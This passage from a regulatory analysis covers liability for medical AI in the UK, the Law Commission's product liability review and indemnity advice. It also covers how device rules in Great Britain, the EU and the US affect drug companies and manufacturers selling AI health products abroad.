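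Medical Protection has a financial interest in this, because it helps doctors pay the cost of claims and would save money if manufacturers paid more of it. But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has no such interest, reached a similar view four days later. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that technology companies had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, although those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

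The best reply is that the Commission was the wrong body to rewrite this law. It advised the MHRA, which has no power to change the 1987 Act. The Act also covers cars and kettles as well as medical software, and a special definition for healthcare could create new disputes over which definition applied to a product. The Law Commission, an unrelated body that reviews the law of England and Wales, was already working on reform.

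This is a good answer on who should draft the new law, but it does not fully excuse the omission. The Commission's remit included how to manage and distribute legal liability for adverse outcomes, as Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) noted. Respondents to the call for evidence were also unusually united. O'Reilly reported that 77% to 88% of each group thought the legal framework on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. The Commission could have told the Law Commission what patients and clinicians needed from the reform without trying to draft it.

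### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Law Commission opened its public consultation on 8 October 2026, two days after the government responded to the healthcare Commission. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

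The provisional proposals, listed in the Law Commission's *Product liability*, deal with most of the problems in the fracture case:

- The definition of a product would include software and AI systems, even if the customer downloads them.
- The law would be clearer about who is liable when somebody substantially modifies a product after supply, which could cover major updates.
- In cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, a court could presume that a product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise.
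- The final time limit for claims, now ten years from supply, would become 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear, and would restart after a substantial modification by the producer.

The presumption could be the most valuable change for patients, because they often cannot get the evidence to prove a defect. Its value depends on what counts as exceptional. If opaque AI is common in hospitals by 2030, a manufacturer could argue that the difficulty of examining it is not exceptional.

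Developers reasonably object that a small company could face claims over a program it designed and tested carefully, and that higher insurance costs might keep useful products off the market. The Law Commission proposes to keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. One of these protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of opaque models would probably use this defence often, so its wording may matter as much as the new definition.

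None of this will help a patient harmed in 2026. After the final report, ministers would have to accept the recommendations and Parliament would have to change the law. The new law would probably apply only to products supplied after the change.

### What insurers and indemnifiers advise now

NHS Resolution published guidance on AI claims on the day the Commission reported. It confirmed that its existing schemes cover negligence claims involving AI, subject to their usual terms. The schemes cover claims arising from pilots in which a member trust diagnoses or treats NHS patients, and from an employee's use of an unapproved tool while treating an NHS patient. However, they do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

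A patient's compensation is therefore fairly secure once they have proved negligence by the NHS, but it is less certain whether the NHS can recover any of that money. NHS Resolution advises organisations to require in their contracts that the manufacturer has adequate indemnity cover, and to set out a clear route of recovery. Without enough cover, a manufacturer may be unable to pay what it owes under an indemnity. For example, a start-up with £1 million of insurance could not meet a claim for a severe brain injury, which can exceed £10 million.

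Most of the other advice concerns evidence. Hospitals should be able to show which version of a tool they were using on a given day, how they monitored it for performance drift and how staff could report problems. NHS Resolution also wants records of how clinicians considered an AI output and any reasons for following or overriding it. It asks organisations to report potential claims early. Clyde & Co goes further for chatbots, recommending that clinicians record why they used the tool, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it.

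A doctor who sees 30 patients in a shift could not write all that for every X-ray. A more realistic system would log the version and result automatically and ask for a written reason only when the doctor overrides the program or the decision carries a high risk. Detailed logs can also help the patient, because the trust will find it hard to argue that anyone checked the result if the record shows that the doctor approved it after two seconds.

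Medical Protection advises doctors who use AI scribes to make sure the notes reflect the consultation accurately and leave out nothing relevant. A doctor who signs a summary without reading it may have to defend it years later.

Private clinicians and companies cannot assume they have the same cover as an NHS trust. Clyde & Co warns insurers about "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly include nor exclude losses from decisions made with AI. A clinician with such a policy might discover the gap only after a patient makes a claim. Before using a new tool in private practice, clinicians should ask their insurer or indemnifier to confirm in writing that it covers that use.

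## What changes for biopharma and for companies selling abroad

A drug company may use AI to search for molecules, run a factory, find patients for a trial and adjust the dose that someone takes at home. The accepted recommendations clearly cover only the last of these, which is AI supplied for patient care. In the announcement that Bone quoted, the government called its plans an approach to "AI device regulation", and software for inventing or making medicines is not a medical device.

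### Which of a drug company's AI uses the reforms reach

The MHRA does not approve the software companies use to discover medicines. If a model proposes 10,000 molecules and one becomes a drug, the MHRA assesses the drug under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, using laboratory and clinical evidence. The company would have to justify the model in detail only if it submitted the model's prediction as part of that evidence, for example to replace an animal safety study. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI systems that companies develop and use solely for scientific research.

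Manufacturing has stricter rules. A medicines factory needs a licence from the MHRA and must follow good manufacturing practice, the standards that inspectors enforce. If a company uses an AI camera to reject cracked vials, it must prove that the camera catches them reliably and control any change to it. In 2025 European regulators and an international group of inspectorates that includes the MHRA consulted on a draft annex about AI. The draft would keep generative AI, and models that continue learning during use, out of tasks critical to a medicine's quality. For devices, the Commission instead accepted that models will change and tried to control how they do.

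AI used to test a medicine can fall under medical device rules as well as clinical trial rules. To run a trial, a company needs the MHRA's authorisation and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee under the 2004 regulations, as amended. Only these rules apply to a program that searches records for eligible patients or tidies the results. But a program that analyses scans to determine which participants get a higher dose may be a medical device under investigation, and the company may have to notify the MHRA about it separately.

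The Health Research Authority (HRA) would normally also be involved. Denniston said in *HRA supporting new National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* that the HRA oversees all clinical trials of AI health technologies in the NHS. Its request for a clearer line between research and other uses of AI matters to drug companies too, because a hospital could reasonably see the same program as a trial tool or as part of ordinary care.

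AI supplied for patient care, such as an app that calculates insulin doses, falls within device law if its purpose is medical, even if a drug company gives it away with a medicine. Its advice also has to agree with the medicine's licence. If a medicine's licence sets a maximum of 10 mg a day and the app can recommend 12 mg, the company is telling patients to exceed the licensed dose. If the MHRA lowers the maximum for people with kidney disease, the company has to update the app quickly, so a change control plan could be as useful to a drug company as to a software firm.

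### A medicine that depends on an AI program

Suppose a company develops a lung cancer drug that helps only some patients, and a partner develops a program that identifies those patients from chest scans. The trial enrols only patients selected by version 1 of the program. The MHRA licenses the drug, but the program would probably be in Class IIa, so an approved body would have to certify it.

The MHRA aims to decide a standard national application for a medicine within 150 days, excluding the time the company takes to answer questions. An approved body's timetable depends on its contract and workload. The durations in this table are invented but plausible.

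| Months after the trial | Medicine | AI program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The company applies to the MHRA | The partner applies to an approved body |
| 6 | The company answers the MHRA's questions | The partner retrains the program, creating version 2 |
| 10 | The MHRA grants the licence | The approved body is still reviewing version 1 |
| 18 | The medicine has had a licence for eight months | The approved body certifies version 1 |

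For eight months, doctors can prescribe the drug, but hospitals cannot buy the program that shows who should get it. If 50 patients a month became eligible, 400 would do so during the gap. Doctors could prescribe without the program, but if it normally selects a quarter of patients, nobody has shown a benefit for most of those who would be treated.

US approval could widen the gap between the drug's arrival in Britain and the program's. Since January 2024, the MHRA has had a procedure for recognising medicines approved by trusted foreign regulators, with targets of 60 or 110 days. Britain has no equivalent yet for devices authorised in the US, so the drug could arrive in a few months while the program still needed a UKCA or CE mark.

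Version 2 can also change which patients get the drug. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, version 1 selects 250 and version 2 selects 300, with 230 in common. The update would deny the drug to 20 patients whom the trial evidence supports treating, and offer it to 70 who would not have qualified for the trial. The partner can find these differences by running both versions on stored scans, provided the trial kept the scans of patients it turned away. But those patients never took the drug in the trial, so their scans cannot show whether it would have helped them.

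The kind of update that improves an ordinary cancer detector could therefore weaken the evidence for a drug. The companies can reduce the risk by agreeing to keep version 1 until both approvals are complete. Any later change control plan should state how closely a new version's selection of patients for the drug must match version 1's. The companies should also start the slower application first and decide in their contract who pays if one product is late.

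If the program read slides of tumour tissue, it would be an in vitro diagnostic and different rules would apply. In Great Britain, the makers of most such tests still declare conformity themselves, so the program might be ready before the drug. In the EU, it would be a "companion diagnostic", a test essential for using a particular medicine safely and effectively. It would need certification from a notified body, the EU's equivalent of an approved body, which would first have to consult a medicines regulator.

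Britain plans to move closer to the EU on in vitro diagnostics. The law firm McDermott reports that ministers will update their classification through the amended 2002 Regulations. According to DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, the draft allows five years of transition for these products and three for general devices. If the regulations take effect in June 2027, some self-declared tests could remain on sale until 2032.

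### Selling the same product in Britain, the EU and the US

A company that sells one program in all three markets has to follow three sets of rules on updates, and in the EU it will also have to comply with a general AI law.

| | Great Britain | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Approved body for Class IIa and above | Notified body for Class IIa and above, which includes most diagnostic software | The FDA itself reviews most diagnostic software |
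| Planned updates | Draft regulations would allow agreed plans from June 2027 | The AI Act provides for changes planned in advance, but device rules also apply | Congress allowed agreed plans in December 2022 |
| General AI law | None | AI Act | None that adds a separate federal check on devices |
| Generative AI | Device law applies if the intended purpose is medical | Device law and the AI Act | Device law applies according to intended use |

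#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI-enabled medical device as high-risk if the EU's device rules require a notified body to assess it. Its manufacturer will need to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among others. Much of this overlaps with the device rules, but a careful manufacturer would still have to check one set against the other.

An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the dates when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stand-alone category includes systems that triage emergency patients, so a company with such a product should take advice on whether the earlier date applies.

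Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarified the scope of the grace period for products already on the EU market before the relevant date. These products generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. A manufacturer that often retrains its model could therefore lose the exemption with its first major update.

Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives the same 2028 date for medical devices but calls it unfortunate that devices did not get the same treatment as machinery. It also describes new rules on how notified bodies quote prices and keep to timelines. These will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, so a company about to sign in December 2026 might gain from waiting until then. However, notified bodies doubt they have the resources to comply, and a company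 would gain little from deadlines they miss.

#### The US approach

The FDA reviews a change control plan as part of the device application, and the manufacturer can then make the agreed changes without a new application. In Britain, an approved body would approve the plan, and the manufacturer would have to put it in the product's technical documentation, according to Latham & Watkins. The FDA and the MHRA have agreed common principles for these plans, so a company could write one set of tests for both, though it would still need two approvals.

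Suppose the company releases four versions a year under its US plan, and its notified body takes four months to review each one. European hospitals would always be at least one version behind American ones. The company would have to support several versions and keep their safety data separate, which could cost a small firm more than the retraining.

The FDA has not created a separate approval route for generative AI devices. Its digital health advisers discussed these devices in November 2024 and discussed those for mental health a year later. As in Britain, whether device law applies depends largely on the product's intended use.

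The US and UK differ on which software counts as a medical device. US law excludes some decision-support software if a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, but it does not exclude software that analyses scans. The MHRA regards a program that suggests diagnoses as a device even if a clinician reviews them. An American company could therefore sell such a program at home without FDA authorisation, then enter the UK market with no foreign approval for the MHRA to rely on.

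### British routes that use foreign approvals

Britain now has recognition for devices, which means it accepts a foreign mark such as the CE mark as it stands. Hill Dickinson confirms that Britain has no formal reliance route, in which the MHRA would use a foreign regulator's decision as the basis for its own certificate.

| Basis for selling in Great Britain | In force now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
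| UKCA mark | Yes | Agreed plans for updates, from June 2027 |
| CE mark | Yes, until June 2028 or June 2030, depending on the device | Indefinite recognition under the current EU regulations, and more time for devices certified under the older directive |
| Approval in the US, Canada or Australia | No | A certificate of international reliance, from about mid-2028 |
| EU compliance, where the British risk class is higher | No reliance route | A reliance route for these devices |

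The proposals on CE-marked devices come from a consultation that closed on 10 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* advises manufacturers to expect continued recognition. That forecast is sensible because withdrawing recognition would disrupt the supply of most devices. The expiry dates remain in force until ministers change the law, so companies should still plan for them.

MHRA's consultation document, *Medical devices regulations*, proposes a reliance route for products that meet EU rules but fall into a higher class under the 2002 Regulations. Makers of some AI chatbots might need this route if the 2027 consultation on classification led Britain to put their products in a higher class than the EU does.

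The start date for the UK routes that rely on US, Canadian and Australian approvals has slipped. In an earlier press release, the MHRA promised these routes from 2027 and listed the three main types of FDA authorisation that would qualify. Medilink South West now expects the relevant part of the regulations to take effect 18 months after ministers make them, probably between April and September 2028.

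Only some AI products will benefit from the international reliance routes. Trust's *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach* reports that the government originally planned to exclude software but reversed that decision. The MHRA has since said that the routes will include "specific software" that meets criteria for equivalence with British requirements. A company cannot assume its product qualifies just because the FDA has cleared it.

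A manufacturer with a certificate would also still have to meet British requirements. Hill Dickinson's *MHRA* lists English labelling and compliance with the British surveillance rules among the conditions for reliance in the CE-mark consultation. The certificate would give access to the British market but not a UKCA mark. Foreign manufacturers would still need a UK responsible person, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

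A manufacturer with an FDA-approved change control plan needs to know whether its British certificate will remain valid after each planned update, since a British plan would require a UK approved body's consent. It should get the MHRA's answer in writing before promising British hospitals the same versions as American hospitals get.

### Whether to launch in the UK first

The best reason to start in Britain is access to the NHS. In a press release promoting the UK to manufacturers, the MHRA described a single system covering more than 65 million people, with trusted data and connected care. But NHS trusts often buy products separately, so a British launch does not reach all those patients at once. A company with a willing NHS hospital could still gather evidence there that also supports its applications abroad. It might also join the AI Airlock, or later use staged authorisation if the government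 introduces it.

A UKCA mark does not allow a company to sell in the EU or the US. A CE mark is currently accepted in the EU, Northern Ireland and Great Britain, so for many companies one European assessment is better value than a separate British one. The US offers a larger market and an established system for planned updates, and from 2028 FDA authorisation may shorten the route into Britain.

Recognising foreign approvals makes the UK easier to enter but gives companies less reason to launch there first. The MHRA hopes to keep the UKCA route attractive by focusing it on technologies that are new to the market, including AI devices. At present, launching in Britain first makes most sense for products that device law does not cover, products correctly classified as Class I, and products that need a particular NHS partner. A company whose diagnostic program needs outside certification would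 usually do better to start with the CE mark or the FDA.

Much of the published case for a British commercial advantage consists of aims and expectations. The MHRA includes attracting investment in the Commission's mission, ministers expect device reform to support economic growth, and Gowling WLG expected early movers to benefit. None of these statements compares sales, investment or launch times between companies that started in Britain and companies that started elsewhere. The evidence on which route companies use is firmer. CE-marked devices make up 90% of devices in Great Britain, a figure that Sidley's *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (2026) also reports. Some of that share reflects the years when Britain was in the EU, but it still suggests that few companies have found a separate British assessment worthwhile.

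#### What an investor or acquirer should check

An investor should separate revenue a company can earn under present law from revenue that depends on a proposal. Suppose an American company, relying on its FDA clearance, forecasts British sales of £500,000 a month from January 2028. If the reliance route did not open until July and the certificate took another three months, the company would lose nine months of sales, or £4.5 million, and a start-up with little cash might not survive the delay.

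The investor should also check the product's class by comparing its intended purpose with the company's advertising in each country, then estimate the cost of moving from Class I to Class IIa. If the company sells under a CE mark, the investor should read the certificate and check when it expires. A buyer of assets rather than shares also needs to know whether the certificates can be transferred.

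A company's data rights may be worth more to a buyer than its current model. A hospital may have let the company train one product on its scans without allowing a new owner to retrain that product or build another. If the product is built on another company's language model, the buyer should check how long the supplier must keep the current version available. The buyer can use records of updates, complaints and accuracy in use to check whether the company has monitored its product as promised.

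For an AI program paired with a medicine, the acquirer should confirm that the company still has the exact version used in the trial and the scans of patients the program rejected. If either is missing, the company may be unable to show how later versions differ from the one that supported the drug's approval.

Some deals also need government clearance. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work must notify the government first. Medical software is not automatically exempt. If the parties complete a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is void.
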